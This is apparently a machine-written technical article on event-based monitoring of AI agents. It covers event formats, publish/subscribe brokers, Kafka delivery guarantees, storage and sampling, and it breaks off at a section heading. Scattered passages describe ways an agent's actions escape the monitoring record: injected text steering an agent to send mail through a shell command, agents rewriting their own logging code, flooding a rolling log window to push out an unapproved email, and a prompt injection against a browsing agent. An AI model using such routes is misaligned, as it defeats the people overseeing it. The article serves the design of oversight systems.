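# Event-based monitoring of large populations of AI agents

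## AI agents, events and the parties to a monitoring system

Event-based monitoring is a way of overseeing AI agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them act through tools with limited human direction. Each consequential action an agent takes produces a small structured record called an event. A message system sends the event to logs, to automated checks and to people who examine the records later. Banks and operators of large computer systems have long monitored payments and servers in much the same way. A further reason to monitor agents is that, without a person in the loop, they may take several consequential actions in rapid succession before anyone notices, as Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) warned in *Visibility into AI Agents*. A stream of events is one source of what they called "visibility", meaning information about where, why, how and by whom AI agents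 are used.

Event-based monitoring relies on software to create each event, and the rest of the system can work only with what that software publishes. This is usually the same software that runs the agent.

### From a tool call to a stored record

Suppose a firm runs 20,000 agents, each of which takes 30 external actions an hour (emails, orders and requests to other companies' websites). That makes 600,000 actions an hour, about 167 a second, or 14.4 million a day. The firm has a rule that a person must approve a grant for every external email before it is sent. A grant is a stored permission with its own identifier. No staff could read 14.4 million actions a day, so the firm has to check the rule by machine.

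*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent: it "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a program with a defined set of arguments, such as one that sends an email or runs a shell command. One of the agents, number 7,312, works in purchasing and needs a new delivery date from a supplier. To email the supplier, its language model produces a structured output containing the name of a tool, `send_email`, and the arguments: a recipient, a subject line and a body. The model cannot run the tool itself, so the software around it parses this output, runs the tool, and appends the result to the list of messages that the model receives at its next step. The loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the software reaches a maximum number of steps.

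That surrounding software is the harness. According to *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it determines the system prompts, the tool interfaces, the management of the model's context and the execution policies. Every tool call passes through the harness before it becomes an action, so the harness is also a convenient place to record events. The engine described in the paper works at this point. Adapters for each agent framework detect model and tool calls and translate them into a shared vocabulary. The engine then records when each operation began and ended, whether it succeeded and which earlier operation led to it. Because the record comes from the execution itself, it does not rely on the agent's description of its own behaviour.

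When the mail server accepts the message to the supplier, the harness creates an event stating that agent 7,312 sent an external email. The harness is the producer, the term for whatever creates and publishes events about an agent. It publishes the event to a broker, an intermediary that accepts events, stores them and passes them to subscribers. This arrangement is called publish/subscribe. A subscriber is a program that has registered with the broker to receive certain kinds of events. One subscriber copies every event into long-term storage. Another is a monitor, which looks for a grant that matches the email and raises an alert if it finds none. Some months later, an auditor, a person or body that examines records to test a claim about what agents did, may use the stored events to check the firm's statement that no external email went out last quarter without approval.

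The firm in this example runs the harness, the broker and the monitor, and the auditor may or may not work for it. Chan and colleagues call an organisation in the firm's position the deployer. They point out that a deployer can in principle see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach its own service. A mail provider's records therefore cover less of the agent's activity, but they are valuable if anybody doubts the harness, because the harness did not write them.

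### What one event contains

CloudEvents, a common format for describing events across different software systems, distinguishes an occurrence, which is the thing that happened, from an event, which is the data record of it. A system may fail to record an email that was sent, or record one that was never sent. Each event must include an identifier, a source, a type and the version of the format. A recipient may treat two events with the same source and identifier as duplicates.

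The second widely used format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data programs emit about their own operation. It records each operation as a span, with a start time, an end time, a status and some context. Spans from one run share a trace identity, and each points to the operation that started it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* define a span for executing a tool, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define another for invoking an agent. The event for the supplier email might look like this in the two formats.

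| Field | Value in the example | CloudEvents | OpenTelemetry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifier | a unique string | `id` | the span's identifier; `gen_ai.tool.call.id` for the call |
| Source | the harness instance | `source` | the name of the emitting service |
| Kind | external email sent | `type` | `gen_ai.operation.name` (`execute_tool`) with `gen_ai.tool.name` |
| Time | when the mail server accepted the message | `time` (optional) | start and end of the span |
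| Agent identity | agent 7,312 | an extension attribute, or `subject` | `gen_ai.agent.id`, on the invocation span |
| Correlation identifier | the run, and the grant | extension attributes | trace identity and parent link; `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| Arguments | recipient, subject line, body | the data section | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` (opt-in) |
| Outcome | accepted | the data section | span status; `error.type` on failure; `gen_ai.tool.call.result` (opt-in) |

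The two formats can be used together. CloudEvents supplies an envelope and leaves the contents to the user, while the OpenTelemetry conventions define names for the contents that matter for AI. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for CloudEvents Spans* also defines span attributes for a CloudEvents identifier, source, type and subject, so a firm can follow one event through both formats.

The OpenTelemetry project uses the word "event" more narrowly. According to OpenTelemetry (2025), events are a subset of logs, and OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating Span Events API* describes them as logs with names, which share context with traces. In the broader sense used for monitoring, a published span that reports a tool call is also an event. However, a span with an end time and a status cannot be complete until the action is over, which is too late for a monitor that is supposed to stop an unapproved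 email. The harness would therefore have to publish one event before sending the email and another afterwards, doubling the firm's volume to 1.2 million events an hour.

OpenTelemetry's default record would not be enough to check the firm's rule. The recipient's address is among the tool's arguments, and OpenTelemetry makes arguments and results opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information. It also says instrumentation should not capture model instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, because of storage costs, regulation and the need to give different people access to operational data and user data. The default record of agent 7,312's action therefore shows that a tool named `send_email` ran at a certain moment without an error, but not where the email went. A monitor could not tell whether the email was external or whether a grant covered it. For large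 or sensitive model inputs and outputs in production, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference on the span. A firm could treat email arguments the same way, but the monitor would then also need access to that second store.

The list of attributes for a tool-execution span contains no agent identifier. The identifier is on the span for the agent's invocation, which is linked to the tool-execution span by a shared trace. If the firm loses the invocation span, it has a record of an email but can't tell which agent sent it. Writing the agent's identifier into every event prevents this and adds only a few bytes. Agents that start other agents are harder to track. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that there was a lack of methods for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent. An identifier also helps only with agents that somebody has registered.

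The email rule is entirely about authorisation, but neither of the two spans has a field for a grant of authority or for the person who gave it. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, a vendor's essay, rightly points out that the agent's identifier, name and version establish which software ran, whereas an auditor wants to know who authorised the agent to act, under what constraints, and whether the constraints held. The firm has to define its own fields for this, and other firms will define theirs differently. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standardises internet protocols, and the request for a meeting there on *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* lists a common data model for such records among the work needed, with OpenTelemetry as a possible place to implement it.

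Even the existing names may change. OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* directs readers of the AI conventions to a separate repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article for the vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026. It adds that on 21 August the conventions still had the status "Development" and the repository had no official release. The table uses the attribute names that the project published before the move.

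### Debugging, live monitoring and audit

The same email event can serve a developer, a monitor and an auditor, and they need rather different things from it.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes an architecture in which one component rules on each proposed action and four layers (network, identity, endpoint and data) carry out the ruling. Tallam distinguishes logging from audit by purpose. Logs help developers debug during an incident. Their entries are often free text, written wherever the programmer chose to emit them, with no guarantee that they are complete or consistent, or that anyone could detect tampering. An audit record is for someone who has to reconstruct what the system did and under whose authority, possibly long afterwards and with access to only some of the records. Tallam therefore requires audit records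 to have a fixed schema, be complete, include a means of detecting alteration, and each contain enough context to be interpreted without the others. Tagging a log stream "for compliance", which Tallam describes as the dominant practice, does not meet these requirements.

Tallam writes the audit record for an action *a* as a tuple:

$$e(a) = \langle \Pi, D(a), \mathcal{C}, R, \chi, \mu \rangle$$

For the supplier email, Π is the full chain of delegation, from the purchasing manager through any intermediate agents to agent 7,312. D(a) is the decision. The component can approve or refuse the action, narrow the agent's permissions, or escalate to a person. 𝒞 holds the policy clauses behind the decision, here the rule on external emails. R holds each layer's report on whether it carried out its part, χ holds the identifiers that link this record to related ones, and μ is the cryptographic seal.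 Π and 𝒞 are the main additions to the OpenTelemetry fields, and they answer the auditor's question about authority.

Tallam calls these records "complete by construction", but the architecture produces one record per decision, not per action. An email sent by a route that bypasses the deciding component therefore produces no record. The records cover every action only if every route passes through that component. Tallam argues from the structure of the design that every route does, but does not formally prove it.

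A similar caution applies to auditing from partial evidence. Tallam wants any subset of the records to yield an outer bound on what the agents did, meaning a set of possible actions that includes everything they really did and narrows as more records arrive. This requires the stored evidence to distinguish a missing record from an absence of action. Tallam reports that in a test on a thousand synthetic workflows, reconstruction never left out an action that had taken place. Tallam also reports that the reconstruction never shrank as records were added, which is hard to interpret because by definition it should shrink or stay the same. The property covers only subsets of a full set of records, so it does not extend to actions that nobody recorded.

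Tallam's contrast leaves out live monitoring, which Chan and colleagues treat as a separate measure for overseeing AI agents, alongside activity logs and agent identifiers. The idea was not new in 2024, since they cite a preliminary monitoring system for agents by Naihin and colleagues and present their own proposals for monitoring and logging as extensions of existing schemes. Their real-time monitoring flags problematic behaviour as it happens and may block it, and it does not require anyone to store logs. They compare it to a messaging service's filter that deletes harmful messages at once, as distinct from storing the chats. Some cloud providers already offer business customers language models without logging if abuse monitoring stays on, though Google's arrangement keeps logs for 72 hours. Because the monitor has to decide immediately, Chan and colleagues think it best suited to violations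 of clear rules, such as limits on tools and permissions, leaks of sensitive information or usage caps. It can also combine events from many agents, for instance to detect price movements that suggest collusion. One response they suggest is to pause an action until the deployer has verified that the user approved it, which is close to what the imaginary firm wants for its emails.

In the same proposal, activity logs are records of selected inputs and outputs. Deployers and tool providers keep them so that investigators can trace a harm to its source after an incident. Some harms surface late, so the logs may have to be kept long after the agent stops running. More detailed logs are more useful but also more expensive and more intrusive. Chan and colleagues offered a range of options and did not call for immediate adoption.

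For the supplier email, these purposes require different data. A developer looking into slow mail delivery wants durations and error types, and a sample of one email in a hundred is probably enough. The monitor needs the recipient and the grant identifier in time to act on them, and could then discard both. The auditor can wait for months but cannot work from a sample, because a single exception would disprove a claim that *no* email lacked a grant. The auditor also needs the approver's identity, some assurance that nobody has edited the records, and retention for as long as the inquiry or the law requires. Firms that start from debugging tools tend to collect the data a developer needs and then use it for monitoring and audit as well. OpenTelemetry's conventions, for instance, mark certain attributes as important for deciding which spans to keep, which is sensible for performance work but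 deliberately leaves gaps in the records available for audit.

### How a producer fails

Suppose the firm requires each harness to publish an event within ten seconds of every external action. Distributed systems engineers classify the ways a component can break such a requirement, and four of these classes matter here.

- In a crash fault, the producer stops. From some moment on it publishes nothing.
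- In an omission fault, it keeps running and publishes most events but never publishes certain others.
- In a timing fault, it publishes the event after the ten seconds have passed.
- In a Byzantine fault, it behaves arbitrarily. It may publish an event for an email that no agent sent, enter the wrong recipient, or give the monitor one version of an event and the auditor another, which is called equivocation.

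The last class is named after a puzzle in which Byzantine generals, some of them traitors, must agree on a plan by exchanging messages. It includes the other classes, since a producer that can do anything can also go silent, drop events or delay them. Such a producer can also behave perfectly for a year. A design that copes with crashes therefore offers no assurance against a Byzantine producer, although a crashed producer and a Byzantine one may look identical while no events arrive.

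The absence of an event does not show why it is missing. If agent 7,312 sends its email and the monitor receives nothing, the machine may have lost power just after the mail server accepted the email and before the event was published.

An ordinary bug can also cause an omission fault. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to manually instrument any tool call that automatic instrumentation does not cover. If a programmer adds a second email tool and forgets this step, the fault affects every message sent through that tool and no others.

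The agent may also be compromised. Text planted by an attacker in a supplier's message could lead the model to send its reply through a shell command instead of the email tool. The harness, working as its programmers intended, would then publish a shell command event and no email event. Under the default settings, the shell command event would not include the command itself.

Finally, records may be missing because someone at the firm switched off a category of events to save money or to keep certain emails out of the record.

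A compromised agent can interfere with the producer more easily if the harness does not separate the two well. Pirch and colleagues examined four widely used agents of the OpenClaw type, which are open systems that people run in their own environments and extend with third-party add-ons. In all four, the controls on file access ran at the same privilege level as the code that processes input. Such agents can also modify their own code to extend themselves. If an agent can rewrite the program that records its actions, or that program's settings files, the record is reliable only if the agent does not tamper with them. Pirch and colleagues left out coding agents because those run in more tightly controlled environments, and a firm with a centrally managed harness may well do better than the four systems they tested. Their findings are still a reason not to assume that the separation exists.

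The firm's volume of events makes the ambiguity worse. If one event in ten thousand goes missing for ordinary technical reasons, 60 go missing every hour and 1,440 every day. If somebody deliberately kept an email out of the stream, that would add one more gap to the day's 1,440, and the monitor would have no reason to look at it first. The right response depends on the cause. A crash calls for a restart and a bug for a correction, but a compromised agent has to be isolated quickly, and an operator who suppresses records is a matter for management or a regulator.

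## Routing events from many agents to many monitors

The firm's live monitor, its archive and the program that bills each department for its agents' work all need the event for agent 7,312's email. If each harness sent its events straight to every reader, the firm would have to change the harnesses of 20,000 agents whenever it added a monitor. Publish/subscribe avoids this by keeping the list of readers in the broker.

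### One publisher, several subscribers

Eugster, Felber and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Publish/Subscribe* (2003), describe a basic scheme that needs only a few operations. In the firm it would work like this:

1. The live monitor calls a `subscribe` operation on the broker and states which events it should receive. The broker stores the subscription and does not forward it to any harness.
2. Agent 7,312's harness calls `publish` and hands over the event, labelled with a topic such as `actions/email`. A topic is a named channel for events of one kind.
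3. The broker compares the event with the subscriptions it has stored.
4. The broker delivers the event to every subscriber whose subscription matches. The monitor, the archive and the billing program each get their own copy.

Message queues, an older and closely related design, deliver each message to only one consumer. If the monitor and the billing program took events from the same queue, the monitor would never check the emails that the billing program had taken.

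Eugster and colleagues identify three ways in which the scheme decouples publishers from subscribers. Decoupling in space means that neither side holds references to the other or a count of its members. The firm can add a monitor for leaked customer data without changing any harness, but without a list of publishers, the monitor cannot easily detect that one has stopped publishing. Decoupling in time means that the two sides need not run at the same time, so an auditor can read events from a harness that the firm switched off months ago. Decoupling in synchronisation means that publishing does not block the harness, and that a subscriber can receive an event while doing something else.

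The last of these is awkward for a firm that wants to stop unapproved emails. If the harness publishes an event and carries on, the mail server may accept the email before the monitor has read the event. To hold the email back, the harness has to send the monitor a request and wait for the answer. Eugster and colleagues class this kind of exchange, a remote procedure call, as coupled in both space and time. The firm could reasonably accept that coupling for external emails, even though a slow monitor would then delay the agent, and publish all other events without waiting.

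### Topics and filters

In topic-based subscription, the monitor names a topic and receives everything published to it. Most such systems arrange topics in a hierarchy, so a subscription to `actions` also covers `actions/email` and `actions/shell`. In content-based subscription, the monitor supplies a filter over the event's fields. For example, the filter might select events where the tool is `send_email` and the recipient's domain is not the firm's own.

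Eugster and colleagues compare topics with content filters using the example of a stock broker who wants to buy shares in Telco for less than 100. With topics, the broker's program can subscribe to all stock quotes and discard most of them, which wastes bandwidth. Alternatively, the exchange can split the topic by company and then by price range, which produces many topics and more redundant events. A content filter expresses the condition directly, but each filter has to be checked against every event, so the work grows with the number of subscriptions. They advise using fixed categories for any property with a small set of possible values and filters within those categories for the rest. The firm would then have a topic for each kind of action and, if it needed one, a filter on the recipient's domain.

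A narrow filter can miss relevant events, which is a bigger risk for monitoring than for trading. If the harness leaves the domain blank or writes it in a form the filter does not cover, the monitor never receives the event and nobody gets an error message. For the email rule, it is probably better to subscribe the monitor to the whole email topic and have it separate internal from external messages, because it can then count the ones it could not classify.

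### From a shared file to a partitioned log

The simplest way to collect events from many agents would be to have every harness add lines to a single file. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tested a ledger of this kind. In Jing's design, a policy gate rules on each action an agent proposes, a separate program executes the approved ones, and every ruling and execution goes into one text file. When the benchmark ran its cases one after another, the ledger covered all of them. When several processes wrote at once, the ledger lost 9.66% of records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight, without any warning. Twelve lines were also torn. Programs that read the ledger silently skipped malformed lines, so only a separate count could reveal that anything was wrong.

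Jing repaired this with a lock that lets one process write at a time and forces each record onto the disk. Losses fell to zero in all five repetitions at every level tested, up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The work is a single-author preprint and the tests ran on one Windows machine, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about other systems. The more general warning is that a firm testing its logging with one agent at a time would have missed the fault, because the sequential run had a perfect score.

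Finding a record in a flat file also gets slower as the file grows. At 50,000 lines, Jing's lookups took 676 milliseconds for the oldest record and 164 for a new one. Reading backwards from the end cut the time for a new record to under a millisecond, but the oldest still took 228. Jing estimates that a deployment making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines in a month or two. The firm's 20,000 agents would produce that many events in 75 seconds if each harness published four per action: when the model proposes the call, when the approval decision is made, when the tool starts and when it finishes. That rate is about 667 events a second, or 2.4 million an hour.

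Systems built for such rates use a shared log, a durable, ordered sequence of records that many programs can append to and read. *AgileLog* (Bhat, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the open-source broker Apache Kafka as perhaps the most widely used. Kafka splits each topic into partitions and spreads them over several machines. It adds new events only to the end of a partition, and an event's number in that sequence is its offset. Each partition has a lead machine that handles the writes to it, so the harnesses never compete to write to the same file.

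A producer can attach a key to each event. As Apache Kafka's *Getting Started* explains, events with the same key go to the same partition, and every consumer reads that partition in the order in which the events were written. If the key is the agent's identifier, all of agent 7,312's events end up in one partition. A monitor that runs as several cooperating processes assigns each partition to exactly one of them, so that process can keep a running count of the agent's emails without data from the others. This key works poorly for a monitor that looks for collusion on prices, because the events it has to compare are spread over many partitions and have no common order. A key for the product being traded would suit that monitor better, but it would spread each agent's events over many partitions. A firm that wants to use both keys may have to store the events twice.

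Suppose the firm's topic has 12 partitions. Each receives 4.8 million events a day and, after a week, holds offsets from 0 to just under 33.6 million. A reader's position in a partition is a single integer, the offset of the next event it will read. The live monitor's position is close to 33.6 million. The billing program runs at midnight, so by late evening it is almost 4.8 million events behind in each partition. An auditor who wants the whole week starts at 0. These readers do not interfere with one another, because reading an event does not remove it. Apache Kafka's *Design* contrasts this with messaging systems in which the broker tracks what a consumer has taken and can then delete it. Deletion keeps the store small, but later readers cannot read the deleted events.

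A reader can also move its position back and read the same events again, which is called replay. If someone discovers on Thursday that the monitor has been treating a subsidiary's addresses as internal since Monday, the firm can correct the rule, rewind the monitor to Monday and check those emails again without involving the harnesses.

Replay works only while the broker still has the events. Apache Kafka's *Topic Configs* lists deleting old data as the default policy. Conduktor's *retention.ms*, a vendor's reference page, gives the default retention period as seven days and describes the setting as a commitment on how soon consumers must read their data. An auditor who arrives after the end of the quarter will find almost none of that quarter's events in the broker unless the firm has lengthened the period for that topic or a subscriber has archived the events. Whoever administers the broker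 can lengthen or shorten the period.

A long replay may also slow the live monitor. When all readers are nearly up to date, a Kafka broker serves them from memory and hardly reads its disks, but an auditor working through an old quarter needs data that is no longer in memory. Bhat and colleagues measured a related problem in Kafka, where AI agents exploring data streams raised the mean latency of other work as much as 14-fold and the latency of the slowest 1% of requests 130-fold. Their remedy is to give each agent a fork, a copy of the log that shares the stored data but runs on separate machines. One kind of fork keeps receiving new events from the main log, while anything the agent writes stays in the fork until someone merges it. The agents in their tests did analytics, software testing and supply-chain management, not auditing. Still, a firm that let an AI agent search its event log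 for suspicious emails would put much the same kind of load on the broker.

### Polling a short log

Some platforms for agents offer much less than this. Agentverse, a hosting platform developed by Fetch.ai, listed more than 36,000 agents in its registry in early 2026. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, examined the roughly 204 operations in its documented interface. They found that a developer could obtain an agent's log only by repeatedly requesting its latest entries. Developers could not subscribe to a stream or search the log, and they could see only a rolling window of recent entries. The interface was changing quickly and may have improved since.

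Under this arrangement, the firm's monitor would have to send a separate request for each agent. Checking every agent every ten seconds would take 2,000 requests a second to collect 667 events, so at least two-thirds of the requests would return nothing new. The rolling window is a worse problem. If it held 100 entries (Dey and Viradecha do not give its size) and an agent wrote 500 in ten seconds, the monitor would miss 400 of them. A compromised agent could exploit this by sending an unapproved email and then writing harmless entries until the email had dropped out of the window.

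Kafka's consumers also poll the broker for events, so polling itself is not the defect. Each consumer requests all events after a stored offset, and the broker can hold the request until it has events to send. A consumer that resumes polling an hour late receives the events it missed.

### How much the firm has to store

The firm's stream is modest at 2 KB an event, but it becomes much larger if every event includes the model's whole input. At 256 KiB, that input is roughly 40,000 words of English. The last column assumes three copies of every event, a common production setting for Kafka.

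| Size of each event | Per second | Per day | 90 days in three copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 KB | 1.3 MB | 115 GB | 31 TB |
| 256 KiB | 175 MB | 15.1 TB | 4,080 TB |

Both rows have the same number of agents and events. To reach 15.1 TB a day with 2 KB events, the firm would need about 2.6 million agents instead of 20,000. The broker would allow the larger size, since Apache Kafka accepts batches of up to about 1 MB by default.

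Most of those 15.1 TB would be repetition, because the model receives all of a run's earlier messages again at each step. Kafka can remove some of the duplication by compressing many events together. OpenTelemetry's approach of keeping large content outside the event removes more, if the firm stores each message only once.

*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank whose agents take on new clients by verifying identities, pulling credit histories and flagging compliance risks. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that if the bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, storing and processing the data becomes impractically expensive. They recommend recording less, and specifically not every reasoning step and tool call, but they give no volumes or prices for the bank. The table supports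 their advice on reasoning steps but not on tool calls. Model inputs and reasoning take up most of the storage, while a short event for every tool call comes to 115 GB a day for 20,000 agents, and an ordinary hard drive can hold a month of that.

Leaving out tool calls would therefore lose a lot of information for little saving. Srikumar and Nguyen themselves report that "action" tools, which edit files, run code or make financial transactions, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use between November 2024 and February 2026. If that is right, a growing share of tool calls has effects that someone may later want to trace.

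### When events arrive too fast

The average is 667 events a second, but if a supplier's website fails and several thousand purchasing agents retry their orders at once, the rate may be many times higher for a few minutes. To handle such bursts, the firm can let readers fall behind, slow the agents down, discard events or record less in the first place.

Kafka's designers chose to have consumers fetch events at their own pace because a broker that pushes events can overwhelm a slow consumer. A consumer can therefore fall behind during a burst and catch up later, but one that is always too slow keeps falling further behind. Suppose the live monitor can check only 600 events a second. It falls another tenth of a day behind every day, so after 70 days it is a week behind. Kafka's default retention period is also a week, so from then on the broker deletes events before the monitor reaches them.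 The firm can catch this early by measuring the gap between the monitor's offset and the newest one.

Under back-pressure, a full component makes the one before it slow down, so a broker that cannot keep up slows the harnesses. Each harness holds unsent events in memory, and when that memory is full, it stops the agent until the broker accepts more. This can avoid losing events, but the agents' work stalls, and the stall looks like a quiet period in the record. A harness that crashes also loses the unsent events it was holding. Apache Kafka's designers considered having each producer write to its own disk first. They decided against it for systems with thousands of producers because, in their experience, so many disks would not make the system more reliable and "would be a nightmare to operate".

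The harness can instead discard events and let the agent carry on. The record then has gaps in the busiest minutes, which are often the ones an investigator cares about. An agent stuck in a loop and sending hundreds of emails a minute may cause the overload, and its own events may be among those discarded. The harness can count the discarded events and publish the total later, so the firm knows how many are missing, though not what they recorded.

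Sampling discards events by design. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network security, where operators faced with too much traffic began logging perhaps one packet in 1,000. A sample of that kind is good for estimating how often something common happens. It is nearly useless for finding something rare. If the firm keeps each action with probability *p*, the chance that the sample contains at least one of *n* unapproved emails is

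$$1-(1-p)^n$$

When *p* is one in 1,000, a single unapproved email has a 0.1% chance of appearing in the sample, and it takes 693 such emails for the chance of catching at least one to reach 50%.

The firm also has to sample whole actions rather than single events. If it sampled the approval event and the event for the sent email independently, it would keep both for only one email in a million. Of the emails in the sample, 999 out of 1,000 would lack their approval event and look like violations. The firm can avoid this by sampling on an identifier that all four events share, so that it keeps all of them or none.

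Srikumar and Nguyen mainly propose monitoring riskier agents more heavily. They think firms currently choose what to monitor based on engineering budgets, and they compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to watch by the price of the sensors. An agent that summarises meeting notes needs less attention than one that runs compliance checks on loans. Storing full model inputs for 1,000 high-risk agents and 2 KB events for the other 19,000 would take about 864 GB a day, compared with 15.1 TB for full inputs from all 20,000. Staff time is also limited. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among staff in security operations centres, where thousands of alerts arrive each day.

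Assigning tiers only by agent has a weakness, because an agent's risk can change while it runs. In one of the paper's own examples, instructions hidden in a web page directed Perplexity's browsing agent Comet to a user's banking site to extract login details. A firm that had put a browsing assistant in its lowest tier would have kept its least detailed record of that run. Attackers who know or guess the tiers also have a reason to target the agents that the firm watches least. It seems safer to assign tiers by action as well as by agent, so that any payment or external email gets the fuller record, whichever agent is responsible.

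Tiers can also depend on the result of a light first check. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of its classifiers, which detect policy violations in model outputs, from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share it flagged. Those percentages are for checking outputs, not storing events, but a firm could arrange its storage in the same way. Every action would produce a short event, and the harness would hold the full content until the light check finished, then keep it only if the check flagged it. If the check missed an email that agent 7,312 sent on an attacker's instructions, the firm would still have a record that the email was sent, but not the text that led the model to send it.

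## Delivery and ordering guarantees

Even an event that the firm wants to keep can get lost on the way to the monitor, arrive twice or arrive in the wrong order. A delivery guarantee is a promise about how often, and in what order, a published event reaches its subscribers. Apache Kafka distinguishes three promises about how often:

- At most once: an event may go missing, but no subscriber receives it twice.
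- At least once: no event goes missing, but a subscriber may receive it more than once.
- Exactly once: each event is processed once and only once.

Many systems advertise exactly-once delivery, but according to Apache Kafka, some of these claims do not hold when a producer or consumer fails, when several consumer processes share the work, or when a disk loses data.

### One lost acknowledgement

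Suppose the harness publishes the event for agent 7,312's email with the identifier `e-501`. The broker stores it at offset 8,214 and sends an acknowledgement, but a network fault drops the reply. The harness cannot distinguish this from a fault that dropped the event itself. According to an early Apache Kafka design note, the sender can only retry and risk a duplicate, or give up and declare the message lost.

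| Guarantee | Response of the harness | Result if the acknowledgement was lost | Result if the event was lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At most once | gives up | one copy | no copy |
| At least once | sends the event again | two copies, at offsets 8,214 and 8,219 | one copy |
| Exactly once | sends it again with the same sequence number | one copy, because the broker discards the repeat | one copy |

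The last row requires the broker to recognise the repeat. Kafka's broker assigns each producer an ID, and the producer numbers its messages. If the broker has already stored message 311 from this producer, it does not store 311 again.

When the monitor reads the event, it has to check the email and save its position in the partition, and there is a similar choice about which to do first. If it saves its position first and then crashes, its replacement starts at offset 8,215 and never checks the email. This is called at-most-once processing. If it checks the email first and crashes before saving, the replacement checks the email again and may raise a second alert, which is called at-least-once processing. The second order is clearly better for monitoring, because staff can dismiss a repeated alert but have no reason to look for one that the monitor never raised.

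Duplicates still cause errors if the monitor counts events. An agent with a limit of 30 emails an hour could appear to exceed it because of one network fault. The monitor can prevent this by keeping a list of the identifiers it has processed and skipping `e-501` the second time. With 16-byte identifiers and 4.8 million events a day in each partition, a day's list for one partition is about 77 MB. The monitor has to save the list together with its results, or a crash will erase it. An archive doesn't need the list if it stores each event with its identifier as the key, because a second copy then overwrites the first.

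Deduplication works only if the harness creates an event's identifier once and reuses it for every attempt to deliver that event. If the harness generates a new identifier for each attempt, the monitor records one email as two. Comparing the contents of events instead is unsafe because an agent might really send the same reminder twice, and the monitor would then discard the record of a real email.

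### What the broker's acknowledgement means

Kafka keeps copies of each partition, called replicas, on several machines. One replica is the leader, and the others fetch new events from it. The leader and the replicas that are keeping up with it are called in-sync replicas. According to Apache Kafka, an event is committed once every in-sync replica has added it to its log, and subscribers receive only committed events. A committed event survives as long as at least one in-sync replica does.

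The producer's `acks` setting determines what acknowledgement the harness waits for after sending an event. With `acks=0`, it doesn't wait for any. With `acks=1`, it waits only for the lead machine's acknowledgement. If that machine then fails before the others have copied the event, the event is lost even though the harness received an acknowledgement. With `acks=all`, the harness waits until the event is committed, which can take around 10 milliseconds.

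"All" refers to the replicas that are in sync at that moment. If two of the three machines have dropped out, the harness gets the same acknowledgement even though the event exists on only one machine. The firm can set a minimum number of in-sync replicas, `min.insync.replicas`. With a minimum of two, the broker refuses the event if only one replica is in sync. Conduktor's *min.insync.replicas* explains that if all three replicas are in sync, all three must acknowledge the event, whatever the minimum. When the broker refuses events, the harness has to stop the agent or discard some events. For records that an auditor will rely on, stopping the agent is probably the better choice.

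Kafka also acknowledges events without first forcing each one to disk, because forcing each one can reduce performance by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A power cut that hits all three machines at once could therefore destroy acknowledged events, which is a reason to keep the machines in separate buildings.

If every replica fails, Kafka by default waits for an in-sync replica to return. An administrator can instead let an outdated replica take over, which restores service sooner but may lose committed events. That replica numbers new events from the end of its own log, so an auditor would find no gap in the offsets where events were lost.

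These settings depend on the version of Kafka, and the details here come from the documentation for versions 4.1 and 4.2. SoftwareMill's *Apache Kafka Replica Followers* reports that the 4.3 documentation gives the same rule for when subscribers can see an event. Apache Kafka (2026) released version 4.3.1 in June, and *Kafka Monthly Digest* (Maison, 2026) reported a first release candidate for 4.4.0 on 21 August.

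### Idempotent producers and transactions

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Kafka calls its scheme of producer IDs and sequence numbers the idempotent producer, and Apache Kafka's *Class KafkaProducer&lt;K,V&gt;* says it has been on by default since version 3.0. The scheme also keeps a producer's messages in order when some are retried. Conduktor's *enable.idempotence* adds that the idempotent producer requires `acks=all` and is on by default only if no other setting conflicts with it. A firm that chooses `acks=1` to save a few milliseconds may therefore lose its protection against duplicates.

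The protection lasts for only one producer session. If the harness crashes after the broker has stored `e-501` but before the acknowledgement arrives, the restarted harness gets a new producer ID. If it then publishes the event again, the broker stores a second copy. The same happens if the harness's code calls the send function twice for one event, because Kafka treats the calls as two messages. In both cases, the monitor can still remove the duplicate if the harness reused the identifier `e-501`.

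The send function can also mislead programmers because it normally returns as soon as the event is in the harness's memory. This return doesn't show that the broker received the event. The code has to wait for the result that the function delivers later, or handle the error if the attempt fails.

Kafka can group several writes into one transaction. The monitor can write an alert to a topic called `alerts` and save its new position in the same transaction, so that after a crash either both took effect or neither did. This gives exactly-once processing for programs that read from Kafka and write back to Kafka. The program that reads `alerts` has to request only committed events, because by default it also receives events from transactions that the monitor abandoned. With this setting, it cannot read past an open transaction. Apache Kafka's *KIP 939 Support Participation in 2PC* gives 15 minutes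 as the default limit on a transaction's duration, so one program that hangs could hold up the later events in a partition for that long.

Kafka transactions do not cover outside systems and, according to a draft Apache Kafka proposal, cannot span two Kafka clusters. If the monitor alerts a security officer by text message, a crash at the wrong moment can still lead to two messages or none. An archive that uses an ordinary database can avoid duplicates and losses more simply, by saving its position in the same database transaction as the events so that the two always agree.

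### When an approval arrives after the email

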